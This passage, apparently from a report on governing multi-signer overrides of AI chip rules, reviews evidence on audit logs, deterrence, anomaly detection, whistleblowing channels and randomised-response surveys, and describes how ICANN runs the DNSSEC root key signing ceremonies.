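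The links therefore offer little protection against someone who controls the whole log, unless a person outside their reach keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint. If an outside auditor wrote down 40d2 on Friday, a forger can't produce an altered version of these three entries that still ends in 40d2. The auditor can keep the fingerprint without seeing the entries, so the method also works for confidential records. Each signer of an override could hold a copy, and a forger would then have to corrupt all the copies.

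Entries written since the last fingerprint was sent out can still be altered without detection, so the system should send new fingerprints often. A mismatch shows only that somebody changed the log, so the organisation needs a backup of the log to recover the original entry. If the system never recorded an act, the fingerprints will still match even though the log is incomplete.

### When the risk outweighs the gain

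Economists often describe deterrence with a simple condition. If *p* is the chance of being caught and punished, *F* the cost of the punishment to the offender and *G* the gain from the offence, a person who weighs only these three things will refrain when

*p* × *F* > *G*.

Suppose the payroll clerk would gain £1,500 before the next annual pay review corrects her salary, and that losing her job would cost her £30,000. The log gives a 4.7% chance of detection, and her employer dismisses 60% of the people it catches, so *p* is about 2.8%. The expected cost of the fraud is about £840, which is less than she would gain. If the reviewer reads twice as many entries, the expected cost rises to about £1,680 and she is better off staying honest.

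Deterrence depends on the clerk's own estimate of *p*, so the extra reviews deter her only if she hears about them. Her risk also grows with repetition. If she faces a 2.8% risk each time, she has about an even chance of being caught at least once in 25 attempts. Someone who needs only one improper approval of an override doesn't face this accumulating risk, and the gain may be enormous. If a signer stands to gain £1 million and would lose £2 million if caught, deterrence requires a chance of punishment above 50%.

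In the formula, doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of punishment. In D'Arcy and colleagues' survey of intentions, the penalty's severity mattered more than the chance of punishment, but most field studies have varied the chance of being caught, because employers can change that more easily.

### Reports on waiters who steal

Most restaurant tills record every sale under the waiter's name, whether or not anybody checks the records for theft. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied 392 American restaurants from five chains whose managers began to receive a weekly report on waiters with suspicious transactions. The tills had already been recording these transactions before the reports began. NCR, the supplier, also ran its software over those older records, so the researchers could measure suspected theft the same way in both periods.

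NCR's installation team followed its own schedule, apparently without regard to how much theft each restaurant had. In this natural experiment, the researchers compared the change at each restaurant with the change at restaurants still awaiting installation. Suspected theft fell by 22%, or about $24 a week per restaurant. Weekly revenue rose by $2,975, or about 7%, and drink sales rose by 10.5%.

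The revenue gain was more than 120 times the fall in suspected theft. NCR's software flags only the most blatant cases, so the true amount of theft was probably much larger, and some of the new revenue may be money that waiters used to keep. Pierce and colleagues also suggest that waiters who could no longer steal worked harder for tips, which rose slightly as a share of the bill. Some waiters may have switched to kinds of theft that the software doesn't detect. That would reduce suspected theft but not real theft, and it wouldn't explain why revenue rose.

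Managers rarely dismissed anyone. Many told the researchers that training new waiters was expensive and that accusations caused resentment, so most of them announced the new reports or let the news leak. Theft per hour fell by about the same amount when the researchers compared each waiter only with his or her own earlier record, so the improvement came mainly from waiters who stayed and changed their behaviour. Waiters with a record of suspected theft were more likely to leave, but seldom within two weeks of a report, so they probably quit.

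The 2013 draft concludes that employee misconduct results primarily from management policy. In the published article, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) more cautiously describe policy as an influence alongside individual differences in morality. The published claim fits the evidence better, because the reports changed many waiters' behaviour but the known thieves were also the most likely to quit.

A call-centre experiment gives another reason for caution about treating all employees alike. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) varied how closely an employer monitored its telephone staff to test whether employees are "rational cheaters", who cheat whenever they expect to gain more than they would lose. A significant fraction behaved that way. According to Pierce and colleagues, a higher risk of an audit led some of the workers to fabricate fewer donation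 reports.

The deterrence condition therefore describes some employees well and others poorly. A person who would never steal doesn't need the audit, and someone driven by anger or fear may ignore it. An average fall in cheating helps a call centre, where each false report does little harm. It is less reassuring for an override, where the one person who ignores the audit could do most of the damage.

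### A warning on the same night

Hospital staff sometimes open the records of patients they aren't treating, perhaps because the patient is a colleague or a relative. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) tested a mild response at a large American teaching hospital. In the first seven months of 2018, the hospital's monitoring system caught 444 employees doing this. The hospital emailed 219 of them, chosen at random, the same night to say that the system had identified them as opening a record without a known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised access violates privacy. The other 225 received no email.

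Only 4 of the employees who got the email (2%) did it again during the study, compared with 90 of those who got no email (40%). The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so the difference came from the email alone. Reading the log did little to deter employees who didn't know anyone had read it.

This effect is unusually large, and it was measured from people's actions. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, a survey at a Taiwanese medical centre, instead asked 303 staff about their intentions. The American paper's title calls the trial "nonrandomized", although the text describes random selection, and its methods section mentions a statistical test on hospitals' Medicaid costs that seems to belong to another study. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap between 2% and 40%.

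The trial measured repeat offences by people the hospital had already caught, so it doesn't show how many others the monitoring deterred from a first offence. Some employees may also have misunderstood the rules. The hospital forbids staff to open even a family member's record without prior written permission, and 313 of the 326 repeat violations in the group without emails involved the same patient as the first. An employee following a relative's treatment might stop as soon as somebody explained the rule, but a spy wouldn't need the explanation, and a warning would reveal that the employer was watching. Automatic emails are therefore a good response to curiosity and carelessness, but a poor one when the employer suspects something serious.

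### Raising the chance of an audit to certainty

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) reports the best-known experiment on audits, which used village road projects in Indonesia. Officials running these projects can overstate what they spent and keep the difference. Olken had engineers independently estimate what each road should have cost, and called the gap between their estimate and the village's accounts "missing expenditures".

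The experiment covered 608 villages in East and Central Java, according to J-PAL, a research network that evaluates anti-poverty programmes. Villages normally faced a 4% chance of a central government audit, but officials in randomly chosen villages learned that an audit was certain. Missing expenditures in those villages fell by about 8 percentage points. The 2005 working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption* concludes that this reduction was more than enough to justify the cost of the audits.

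Olken also tested whether ordinary villagers could monitor the officials. Residents of some villages received invitations to meetings where officials had to account for the money. In half of these villages, people also got anonymous comment forms, and the organisers summarised the answers at the meeting. Participation had little effect on average. It reduced missing wages but not missing spending on materials, perhaps because a labourer notices when his own pay is short, whereas a shortage of gravel harms each villager only slightly.

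Overrides could have the same imbalance. If somebody misuses an override to tighten the rules and a company's chips stop working, the company will complain. But if somebody secretly loosens the rules for one user, no particular person loses anything straight away, and the signers' colleagues may not think it is their job to check. Inviting everyone to inspect the log is a weak defence against secret loosening, so the operator should pay specific people to look for it.

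The main audit result should carry over to technical staff in one important respect, the certainty of being audited. The officials knew in advance that auditors from outside the village were coming. An organisation can make review equally certain wherever the number of actions is small. A system administrator may issue thousands of commands a day, so reviewers can read only a sample, but they can examine every override if there are only a few a month.

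Olken's engineers could compare the accounts with the physical road, but reviewers who read only the log have nothing to check it against. They should compare it with evidence that the staff didn't write, such as the rules actually installed on a random sample of chips. Technical work is also harder to audit than a road because few people can judge whether a firmware change is harmless, and those who can may be friends or former colleagues of its author.

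Experts also have more ways to adapt to an audit. Pierce and colleagues cite two studies, including Olken's, which suggest that people may turn to other kinds of corruption when auditors watch one kind closely. The size of the effect Olken found in Java is therefore a poor predictor of how audits would affect software engineers, who face different penalties and could gain far more.

### Software that looks for unusual behaviour

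Since nobody can read millions of log entries, many organisations use software to choose which ones a person should see. The simplest kind applies fixed rules, such as flagging any clerk who changes their own pay. Anomaly detection software learns what each employee normally does, including when they log in and which files they open, and flags departures from that pattern. In principle, it can catch forms of misuse that nobody has thought of.

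*Insight into Insiders and IT* (Homoliak, Toffalini and colleagues, 2018) started from 322 works on insider threats, but the methods proposed in this field are often poorly tested. *Towards More Effective Insider Threat Countermeasures* (Gonzales, Huang and Yang) reviewed about ten years of technical proposals and found that testing was often weak. Several tests used synthetic data, meaning made-up logs in which researchers had planted made-up attacks. One model was tested on only 30 users, and some proposals gave no accuracy figures.

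Researchers use synthetic data because employers don't like to share their staff's logs and confirmed cases of serious misuse are rare. But software trained on this data learns to find what the researchers imagined an insider would do. Invented employees may also be more predictable than real ones, who change projects, cover for sick colleagues and work odd hours before a deadline.

Even the test scores are less impressive than they look. One method in the review scored 0.83 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This means the software gives a randomly chosen malicious case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen innocent one 83% of the time. Among 1,000 innocent cases, about 170 would therefore score higher than a typical malicious one, and an analyst working down from the highest score would have to clear all of them before reaching it.

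Another method had a false-positive rate of 5%. If an employer used it to check 2,000 staff once a day, it would flag about 100 innocent people daily, and most alerts would be false because few staff are real threats. At half an hour each, clearing the false alerts would take 50 hours of work a day. Analysts who can't keep up will start closing alerts unread, which makes the log no more useful than the unread printout.

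A higher threshold for alerts would reduce the workload but miss more cases, as it does with the polygraph. NCR designed the restaurant software to miss many thefts so that it would hardly ever flag an honest waiter, and flagged theft still fell by a fifth. For deterrence, a short list of alerts that managers believe may be more useful than a long one they ignore.

Fixed rules also have better evidence from real insiders. The American hospital's system flagged people who opened a record without being on the patient's care team or having permission, and investigators later confirmed that all 444 employees in the trial had broken the rules. A hospital can define unauthorised access in advance, and the operator of an override can do the same by listing the approved changes, then flag any installation that doesn't match one.

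Anomaly detection makes more sense as a supplement, particularly against someone using a stolen account, who is likely to behave differently from its owner. It is weaker against an insider who misuses information he handles every day. Before relying on it, an employer could copy NCR's idea and run the software over old logs that contain confirmed cases, to see how many of those cases and how many innocent people it would have flagged.

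### The cost of fear

People whose decisions may later be investigated have an incentive to avoid decisions that could look bad, even if they are good. Government-owned banks in India are an extreme example. Their employees counted as public servants, so the authorities could treat a loan that went wrong as possible corruption. An investigation could last years, and a banker could miss a promotion because of it even if they were cleared.

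*Default and Punishment* (Banerjee, Cole and Duflo, 2009) tracks lending at about 43,000 Indian bank branches, most of which never reported a fraud. After investigators found a fraud at a branch, they were almost 30 times as likely as usual to find another there in the next year, so the remaining staff had good reason to expect scrutiny.

In the quarter after a discovery, credit at the branch grew about 3.7 percentage points less than at other branches. Ordinary growth was 3.5% a quarter, so lending practically stopped growing. After two years the branch's credit was about 20% lower than it would otherwise have been. The fraudulent loans were far too small to explain the shortfall. Branches also shifted towards safer industries, and other banks in the town didn't make up for the lost lending.

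Some of the fall may have been healthy, for example if branches stopped supporting failing firms or lost an officer who had been lending for bribes. Credit had also grown unusually fast in the six months before the discovery, so part of the slowdown could be a return to normal. Most of the estimates in this draft are not corrected for errors that persist over time. With the correction, three of the eight later quarters no longer show a clear fall, although the large drop in the first quarter remains.

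The best evidence that fear played a part is that lending also fell briefly, by about 0.8%, at other branches of the same bank in the same town that had no fraud of their own. The formal penalties don't seem severe enough to explain the reaction. The Central Vigilance Commission, India's anti-corruption body, published the names of 76 senior bank officers it had found guilty. Most only lost some pay, 21 lost their jobs, and one faced criminal charges. Banerjee and colleagues think the investigation itself was a large part of the burden, and an investigation can be almost as hard on the innocent as on the guilty.

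In 1999 the commission tried to reassure lenders by clarifying its rules in a special chapter on banks in its manual, but lending fell about as much after later frauds as it had after earlier ones. In 2004 the government removed junior loan officers from the commission's jurisdiction.

The bankers could be investigated for a bad loan but weren't rewarded for a good one, so refusing was the safe choice. Override signers could face the same incentive. Personal liability for improper approvals gives them a reason to refuse a bribe, but if nobody examines their refusals, they may also refuse an urgent repair or let a necessary renewal lapse. Reviewers should therefore examine refusals and delays as well as approvals, and judge each decision by what the signer knew at the time. If they routinely review every decision, signers also have less reason to see a review as an accusation.

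## Anonymous reporting channels

Lang cites a defence study of insiders who took sensitive material, in which 73% used no technological means to get it out. An audit log may have had little to record in those cases, and the insiders' colleagues were better placed to notice something. A reporting channel is useful only if those colleagues speak up and somebody acts on their reports.

### From suspicion to action

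Before an assistant in a hospital pharmacy can report the chief pharmacist for stealing painkillers, she has to notice that the stock counts are wrong and decide that theft is a likely reason. This is hard because most warning signs have innocent explanations. In Lang's example, an employee who slurs his words and seems confused may be drunk, but he may also be a diabetic with low blood sugar.

The assistant then has to decide whether to speak, and to whom. According to ACFE, whistleblowers who don't use a formal channel most often go to their direct supervisor, who received 32% of such reports. The assistant suspects her own supervisor, so she needs another route. If she finds one, whoever receives her report has to take it seriously and check the stock. The hospital also has to protect her afterwards, or her colleagues will learn to keep quiet.

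Lang writes that in most of the insider incidents investigators have assessed, someone in the organisation knew of worrying behaviour and either didn't report it or reported it to people who mishandled it. Hindsight probably makes the signs look clearer than they were. Investigators who interview a spy's colleagues will usually find one who noticed something odd, but they might find the same if they interviewed a loyal employee's colleagues.

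The assistant can report anonymously, so that even the recipient doesn't know who she is, or confidentially, so that the recipient knows her name but promises not to pass it on. A confidential report is easier to investigate, because the recipient can ask her which counts were wrong and judge how she knows. But she has to trust the recipient, and a court or a determined manager may force the recipient to reveal her name. An anonymous web form with a numbered mailbox is a reasonable compromise, because she can return to the mailbox to answer questions without giving her name.

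### What the figures on tips mean

Tips first exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's 2026 data, compared with 15% for internal audit and 13% for management review. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Only 14% of the tips were anonymous, so anonymous tips exposed roughly 6% of all the frauds (14% of 43%), though the categories overlap slightly. Most people whose tips exposed a fraud were willing to identify themselves to someone, so the overall success of tips is weak evidence for the value of anonymity. The 6% may still include frauds that nobody would have reported under their own name.

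The 43% is also a share of discovered frauds only, so it depends on how well other methods work. Suppose there are 1,000 frauds, of which tips expose 86 and all other methods expose 114. Tips then account for 43% of the discovered frauds but only 8.6% of the total. If better audits raised the number exposed by other methods to 228, the share for tips would fall to 27%, even though tips still exposed 86 frauds. A high share for tips can therefore mean that employees are alert, that auditors miss many frauds, or both.

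Tips also tend to come late. Frauds exposed by a tip had lasted a median of 12 months, compared with 7 months for those caught by automated transaction monitoring. This may be partly because software catches the kinds of fraud that leave a clear pattern in the accounts. Colleagues may also wait until they are sure before reporting.

ACFE recommends training staff to recognise fraud, which may be worth the cost of a short course. Employee tips exposed fraud about 20% more often at victim organisations with such training than at those without it. ACFE says that trained employees were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed fraud, but this only compares the 71% of employee whistleblowers who had been trained with the 29% who had not. The 20% figure allows for the fact that 67% of the victim organisations trained their employees, so trained staff should supply about two-thirds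 of the tips even if the training had no effect.

In ACFE's data, the median loss was only 7% lower at victim organizations that offered rewards for tips than at those that didn't. Rewards may still work, because a reward that exposes large hidden frauds also raises the median.

### Companies that receive more reports

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) found that more internal reports were associated with fewer lawsuits and government fines, and with smaller amounts paid. They used nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies, supplied by NAVEX Global, which runs reporting systems for its clients. A manager who takes a rise in reports as a sign that the company is in trouble may therefore be wrong.

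The two researchers gave figures for an earlier version of the study in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). Companies whose use of the system was one standard deviation higher had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%.

Companies with more reports faced fewer lawsuits, which suggests that the number of reports doesn't mainly measure how much is going wrong. This is a good reason not to judge managers by how few reports they receive, but a weaker reason to believe that the reports prevented lawsuits. Companies that used their reporting systems more were also more profitable, and those with weaker corporate governance used them less, so good managers may both encourage staff to speak up and avoid lawsuits for other reasons.

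The causation could also run the other way. Stubben and Welch mention that managers may see the reporting system as a paper trail that an opponent's lawyers could demand in court. A company that expects lawsuits would then have a reason to discourage reports, and few reports would be followed by many lawsuits even if reporting had no effect on lawsuits.

The reports also cover far more than abuse of access. About 55% concerned personnel matters such as discrimination and harassment, 12% misuse of company assets, and 0.7% accounting. The accounting share fell after a 2010 law offered rewards to people who took their information outside the company. An override operator should expect most reports to be about bad managers and unfair treatment. It still has to read them all, partly because a badly treated signer may be easier to recruit.

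### When an anonymous report names its author

Removing the name from a report doesn't protect the writer if the contents identify them. Suppose four signers attend a meeting where one of them proposes approving an improper override. If the operator receives an anonymous report about it, the accused signer knows that one of the other three wrote it. If only one other person was there, the accused signer knows exactly who wrote it.

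If the operator investigates only when somebody complains, the accused can tell from the investigation that somebody has, without seeing the report. The problem is worst for the most valuable reports, because an organisation keeps its most sensitive work to a few people, and the accused therefore has few people to suspect.

One remedy comes from survey research. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response, which hides true answers among random ones. Suppose an employer asks 600 staff whether they have seen a colleague misuse access, and 60 of them have. Each person secretly rolls a die. Anyone who rolls a 1 or a 2 must answer yes, and everyone else must tell the truth. About 200 people answer yes because of the die, and 40 of the other 400 answer yes because they have seen misuse. The employer gets 240 yeses and can't tell which are which, but can work out the total:

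true share = (recorded share of yeses − share of forced yeses) / (1 − share of forced yeses).

Here the recorded share is 40% and the forced share is a third, so the formula gives 10%, or 60 people.

The method relies on people following the instruction. Someone who rolls a 1 but has seen nothing may not want to say yes, in case it causes trouble. If enough people refuse, a yes again means that the person probably saw something, so witnesses lose their protection and stop saying yes too.

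Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, avoid this by having the survey system add the random answers, which they call hard garbling. The system keeps every yes and turns a fixed share of the noes into yeses. If that share is 20% and 10 of 100 staff say yes, the system records about 28 yeses. The formula recovers the 10%, but only 10 of the 28 people recorded as complaining did so. Each of the 28 can truthfully say that the system may have changed their answer.

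### The trial in Bangladesh

Boudreau and colleagues tried hard garbling in a phone survey of 2,245 workers at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Interviewers from a local university called the workers outside working hours and asked whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to direct questioning or to garbling, in which the system recorded a random fifth of the noes as yeses. The table shows the share who reported each kind of harassment, after correcting for the added yeses.

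| Harassment by the supervisor | Direct question | Garbled question |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 8.7% | 13.5% |
| Physical | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Sexual | 2.8% | 7.7% |

The paper's headline increases in reporting, 290% for physical harassment and 271% for sexual harassment, look larger because their baseline is the most basic version of the direct survey. The researchers also tried having the interviewer chat with workers first and leaving out questions that would identify a worker's team, but neither had a clear effect.

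About 9% of workers got at least one of two test questions about the procedure wrong, so some might have said yes because they were confused. When the researchers counted all of those workers' answers as no, reports of each kind still rose by 3.6 to 3.8 percentage points. The interviewers also asked everyone directly about another sensitive subject, supervisors who obstructed requests for leave, and the two groups answered alike. This suggests that workers responded to the protection itself rather than to a general feeling that the survey was safe.

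The researchers had no independent record of who had been harassed, so they couldn't check whether the additional reports were true. They assumed that few workers would invent harassment, given the stigma. That assumption is plausible in their setting, but less so where a false report could damage a rival. The workers also had to trust the interviewer, who heard their real answers.

The results count against the common rule of waiting for a second person to come forward before acting on a complaint. In teams where at least one worker reported sexual harassment, the chance of a second report was only 8%. For physical harassment, it was 14%. An employer that waited for corroboration would have ignored most of the teams with a problem.

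### Garbling in a small group

Random answers work badly with few people, and an override may have ten signers instead of two thousand. If none of the ten has anything to report and the system turns each no into a yes with a 20% chance, it will record at least three yeses 32% of the time. If one signer makes a genuine report, this rises to 56%. Three yeses would justify a closer look but would be weak evidence of misuse.

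The Bangladeshi survey got more precise estimates by fixing the number of random yeses in advance, at about two in every ten answers. This also gives witnesses less protection, because in a group of ten, a third yes would prove that at least one report was genuine, and the accused could work this out as easily as the operator.

Repeating the question causes a similar problem. If the system makes a fresh random choice each month, someone who always says no has less than a 1% chance of three recorded yeses in a row (0.2³), so a leaked file would expose anyone who had said yes three times. Keeping the same random choices all year would prevent this, but a witness whose recorded answer changed from no to yes would stand out.

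A garbled yes also contains no details. An operator can use such answers to estimate how common a problem is, or as a reason to run an audit, but not to identify which approval was improper. Signers therefore also need an ordinary channel for witnesses who are willing to describe what they saw.

### Acting on a report without exposing its source

The operator should also add randomness to its response. In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) analyse a wrongdoer who threatens to retaliate against a witness if anyone intervenes. If the organisation intervenes only after a complaint, the wrongdoer knows whom to punish, so the threat keeps the witness silent. They conclude that the organisation should sometimes intervene without a complaint and sometimes hold back after one.

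Suppose an operator audits a signer's decisions in 10% of months when nobody has complained and in 30% of months when somebody has. If the signer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody complained, an audit raises that estimate to 75%. It would rise to 100% if the operator audited only after complaints. The audits in months without complaints therefore give the witness some cover, and a complaint still triples the chance of an audit.

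Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest first getting witnesses to complain and only then increasing enforcement, while keeping constant what each intervention reveals. In the example, the operator could double both audit rates, to 20% and 60%, and the signer would still be 75% sure after an audit. The operator would have to carry out more audits that nobody asked for, but these may catch misuse that no colleague saw.

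The advice comes from a mathematical model in which the wrongdoer reasons carefully about probabilities, but a real wrongdoer may retaliate on a hunch. Still, the main recommendation, to hide audits that follow a complaint among routine ones, is easy to adopt wherever routine audits already exist.

### False reports and harsh punishment

Anonymity makes it safer to file false reports as well as true ones. Stubben and Welch mention employees who expect to be dismissed and file complaints to gain legal protection as whistleblowers. An override gives adversaries a stronger motive to file false reports. If the operator suspends every signer who is accused, an adversary could use such reports to remove the honest ones.

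Even well-meant reports will often be wrong when misuse is rare, as with the alerts about cleared staff. Suppose two of 1,000 staff are wrongdoers. If colleagues report one of them and wrongly report 1% of the innocent staff, only about one report in 11 is correct. A report therefore justifies a discreet check of the records. The operator should suspend the signer's access only if the possible harm is too great to wait, and should not treat the suspension as a finding of guilt.

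A channel can be useful even with a low rate of true reports. Chassang and Padró i Miquel find that an organisation can work out limits on how much corruption is taking place even when witnesses have different motives and no hard evidence. They treat witnesses' silence as the first problem. An operator can test the accuracy of reports once it has some.

Severe penalties can make reports less reliable. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models an abuser who, when the penalty is heavy, has good reason to avoid abusing a second person, because two accusers are more dangerous to him than one. Each victim is then less likely to have another victim to support her, but she is more willing to report if she expects others to do so. In the model, reports end up depending on what people expect others to say and carry very little information about what happened. Abuse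 then becomes more common, and one remedy is a lighter punishment.

This complicates the simple condition for deterrence, in which a larger penalty always helps. In an invented example, a clerk faces a 20% chance that a colleague's report will cost him £30,000, an expected cost of £6,000. If the employer doubles the penalty to £60,000 and colleagues' reluctance to ruin him cuts the chance to 8%, the expected cost falls to £4,800. An organisation that depends on colleagues' reports should therefore ask staff how they view the penalty before raising it.

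Very weak penalties cause a different problem. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), a laboratory study, warns that a reporting system may make a company look compliant while misconduct is widespread. It describes mild and hesitant punishment as the usual practice. Staff who see that reports lead nowhere have little reason to risk making one.

### Why cleared staff stay silent

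People with security clearances are trained to watch for warning signs and often have a duty to report them, but many don't. Drawing on US defence research, Lang lists reasons such as loyalty to colleagues, a dislike of informing on people, fear of retaliation, and worry that a colleague will lose his job. Some assume somebody else will report the signs. Others don't know what counts as reportable, whom to tell or what will happen next.

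Anonymity addresses only some of these reasons. It reduces the fear of retaliation, but an employee who doesn't want to end a friend's career will be about as reluctant to do it anonymously. It also doesn't motivate someone who expects another witness to speak. The anonymous comment forms in Olken's Indonesian villages had little effect on average, perhaps partly because no single villager lost much.

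Lang recommends a clearly defined, non-punitive process, in which staff know what happens after a report and can see reporting as a way to get help for a struggling colleague. This suits reports of drinking or debt better than reports of spying, where no one could promise a lenient outcome. It may still help catch spies, because the early signs are often personal troubles, and a colleague might report those if the likely result is a conversation.

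The list of reasons people hold back is well founded, but it doesn't rank them or measure how much each remedy would help. An agency could compare two remedies by randomly assigning some offices a clearer process and others an anonymous form, then counting the reports from each group that turn out to be correct.

### Channels at AI developers

The EU's whistleblower directive requires every organisation with 50 or more staff to have an internal reporting channel and a policy to protect those who use it, according to U4, an anti-corruption resource centre. This is general employment law and covers AI developers in the same way as banks.

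California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires the largest developers to let employees who work on serious safety risks report dangers anonymously inside the company, and to give whoever made the report monthly updates. In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened an outside channel that accepts anonymous reports of suspected breaches of the AI Act. An internal channel can quickly reach someone who understands the system, while an outside one is safer when senior managers are involved.

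Neither law was written with an override in mind. SB 53 protects employees of AI developers, but the people who could see an override misused may work for a chip manufacturer, a repair contractor or a foreign inspectorate. They would need a channel that is run independently of these organizations and accepts reports from workers at any of them.

The main gap is evidence on whether staff use these channels. Starting in 2027, SB 53 provides for annual public figures on the employee reports that California's attorney general reviews. A low count could mean that little is wrong or that staff don't trust the channel. To tell these apart, a developer could survey its staff, with some answers changed at random to protect respondents, and compare the estimated number who have seen a serious problem with the number who reported one.

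## The record of cryptographic quorums

Software can enforce multi-party approval with cryptographic keys, which are long secret numbers. The public record of such quorums comes mostly from the internet's root signing key, whose operators publish nearly everything they do, and from cryptocurrency, where thieves have emptied wallets that required several signatures.

### Counting signatures or splitting a key

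In the simplest arrangement, each signer has a private key that produces signatures and a matching public key that anyone can use to check them. An AI chip could store the public keys of seven signers and install a new rule only if at least three of them have signed it. The signatures also record who approved the rule. But every chip needs an up-to-date list of signers.

The alternative is secret sharing, which splits a single key so that any k of n people can recover it. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

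*y* = 7 + 3*x*,

which crosses the vertical axis at the secret. Ann gets the point (1, 10), Ben gets (2, 13) and Cleo gets (3, 16). If Ann and Cleo meet, they can see that the line rises by 6 over a distance of 2, so its slope is 3. One step back from Ann's point gives 10 − 3 = 7. Ann can't do this alone, because lines through her single point cross the axis everywhere. A secret of 2 with a slope of 8 would fit her share just as well.

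A quorum of three uses a parabola instead of a line, because it takes three points to determine a parabola. Larger quorums need more complicated curves. Real systems also use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so someone with too few shares learns nothing about the secret.

With secret sharing, people must combine their shares to reassemble the key before using it, and anyone who controls the machine where they do this could copy the key. Newer methods, called threshold signatures, let signers produce a joint signature without assembling the key. None of these methods can show whether a signer understood the request, acted under threat or had already lost control of their key.

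### Who guards the internet's root key

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Its security extension, DNSSEC, adds signatures so that computers can recognise forged answers. These signatures form a chain that leads back to one root key, and a thief with a copy of that key could make forgeries look genuine. About four times a year, ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the system, uses the root key to sign the working keys of Verisign, the American company that maintains the top-level list of names.

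ICANN keeps the key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in Virginia and California. The devices never connect to a network, and people have to get past several barriers to use one.

| Barrier | Who has to open it |
|---|---|
| Safe room | A ceremony administrator and an internal witness |
| Safe with the signing devices | One of two safe controllers |
| Safe with the smart cards | One of two other safe controllers |
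| The signing device itself | Three of seven crypto officers, whose smart cards activate it |

This takes at least seven people in four different roles, according to IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020). IANA is the part of ICANN that manages the root zone. Each officer keeps a smart card in a deposit box inside the safe and takes the box's metal key home.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the officers to come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN or Verisign. It also publishes the smart cards' shared PIN, so the protection comes from controlling physical access. Secret sharing divides the backups' encryption key among seven other outsiders. Any five can recover the key, and each must prove once a year that they still have their share.

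IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* names all 14 officers (seven for each site) and all seven shareholders. They come from 17 countries, and four of them have served since 2010. IANA has to repeat background checks only every five years, so the system relies very little on job rotation or continuous evaluation.

### A ceremony in public

A month or two before each ceremony, Verisign sends IANA a file with the public keys it wants signed for the next quarter, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains. At the ceremony, ICANN staff follow a written script line by line. They check the file's fingerprint against Verisign's before they sign, which gives them some assurance that nobody has swapped the file.

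In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one of the officers describes the job as unlocking a deposit box, checking seals and serial numbers, and watching for departures from the script. The officers don't handle the root key themselves. External auditors attend the ceremony. ICANN streams it live and later publishes the recording, with separate footage for the auditors.

Minor departures from the script are common. An officer writing in LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing* says the 57th ceremony, in 2025, was the first without a departure in his two years in the role. ICANN discusses even trivial problems openly. Its *KSK Ceremony 52 Debrief Notes* record two USB drives that failed a few days after passing a test, and a deposit box with a stiff lock. IANA (2026) nevertheless reports a sixteenth consecutive audit of the root key without exceptions, for the period to November 2025. This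 is consistent with the departures, because staff can depart from the script and document it properly without any control failing.

IANA's practice statement estimates that if 5% of the people in trusted roles are dishonest, the chance of a dishonest group large enough to get through the barriers is less than one in a million. The 2025 edition keeps this estimate. At that 5% rate, the chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is 0.38%, or about 1 in 270. The chance that any given pair of safe controllers includes a dishonest one is 9.75%. If only one person can serve as administrator and one as witness, the chance that every barrier has enough dishonest people is about 1 in 11 million. With four eligible people for each of those two posts, it rises to about 1 in 810,000, slightly higher than IANA's figure.

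The estimate assumes that people are dishonest independently of each other. But the administrators, witnesses and safe controllers are all on the operator's side, so a corrupt manager or a government order could influence all of them at once. Only the officers would then remain as a safeguard, and the estimate would worsen to 1 in 270. As outsiders, the officers are the least exposed to a common-cause failure at ICANN, so they matter much more than their share of the seven places suggests.

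They don't remove it entirely. Both sites are in the United States, and the officer writing for APNIC worries that the government could restrict access and keep foreign officers out. Adding a site in another country would help, but it would also give more staff access to a copy of the key.

### When the signers could not reach the key

For ten years, ICANN solved every problem on the day of the ceremony and never needed the standby day that followed, according to Kühne (2020). On 11 February 2020, the lock on one of the safes failed during maintenance. It accepted the combination, but the bolt didn't move. ICANN postponed the next day's ceremony and brought in a locksmith. The work was meant to take a few hours but took two days, according to APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), by another officer. Three officers were able to stay, and the ceremony went ahead on the evening of 15 February.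 ICANN would have lacked a quorum, even with the safe open, if one of them had needed to catch a flight.

The pandemic caused a more serious problem two months later, because officers from all over the world could no longer travel. The signatures from each ceremony last only a few months, and ICANN's board warned of a high risk of widespread outages if nobody renewed them (Murphy, 2020, *Coronavirus could cause "high risk of widespread outages", ICANN says*).

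ICANN decided to go ahead with the key-signing ceremony without the officers in the room. In *Update on KSK Ceremony 41*, Davies, the head of IANA, told the community that four officers were sending their credentials to four surrogates near Los Angeles. The Register (2020) reports that the keys travelled in tamper-proof bags and that ICANN staff stood in for the officers. ICANN produced signatures covering nine months instead of three to avoid the same problem in July.

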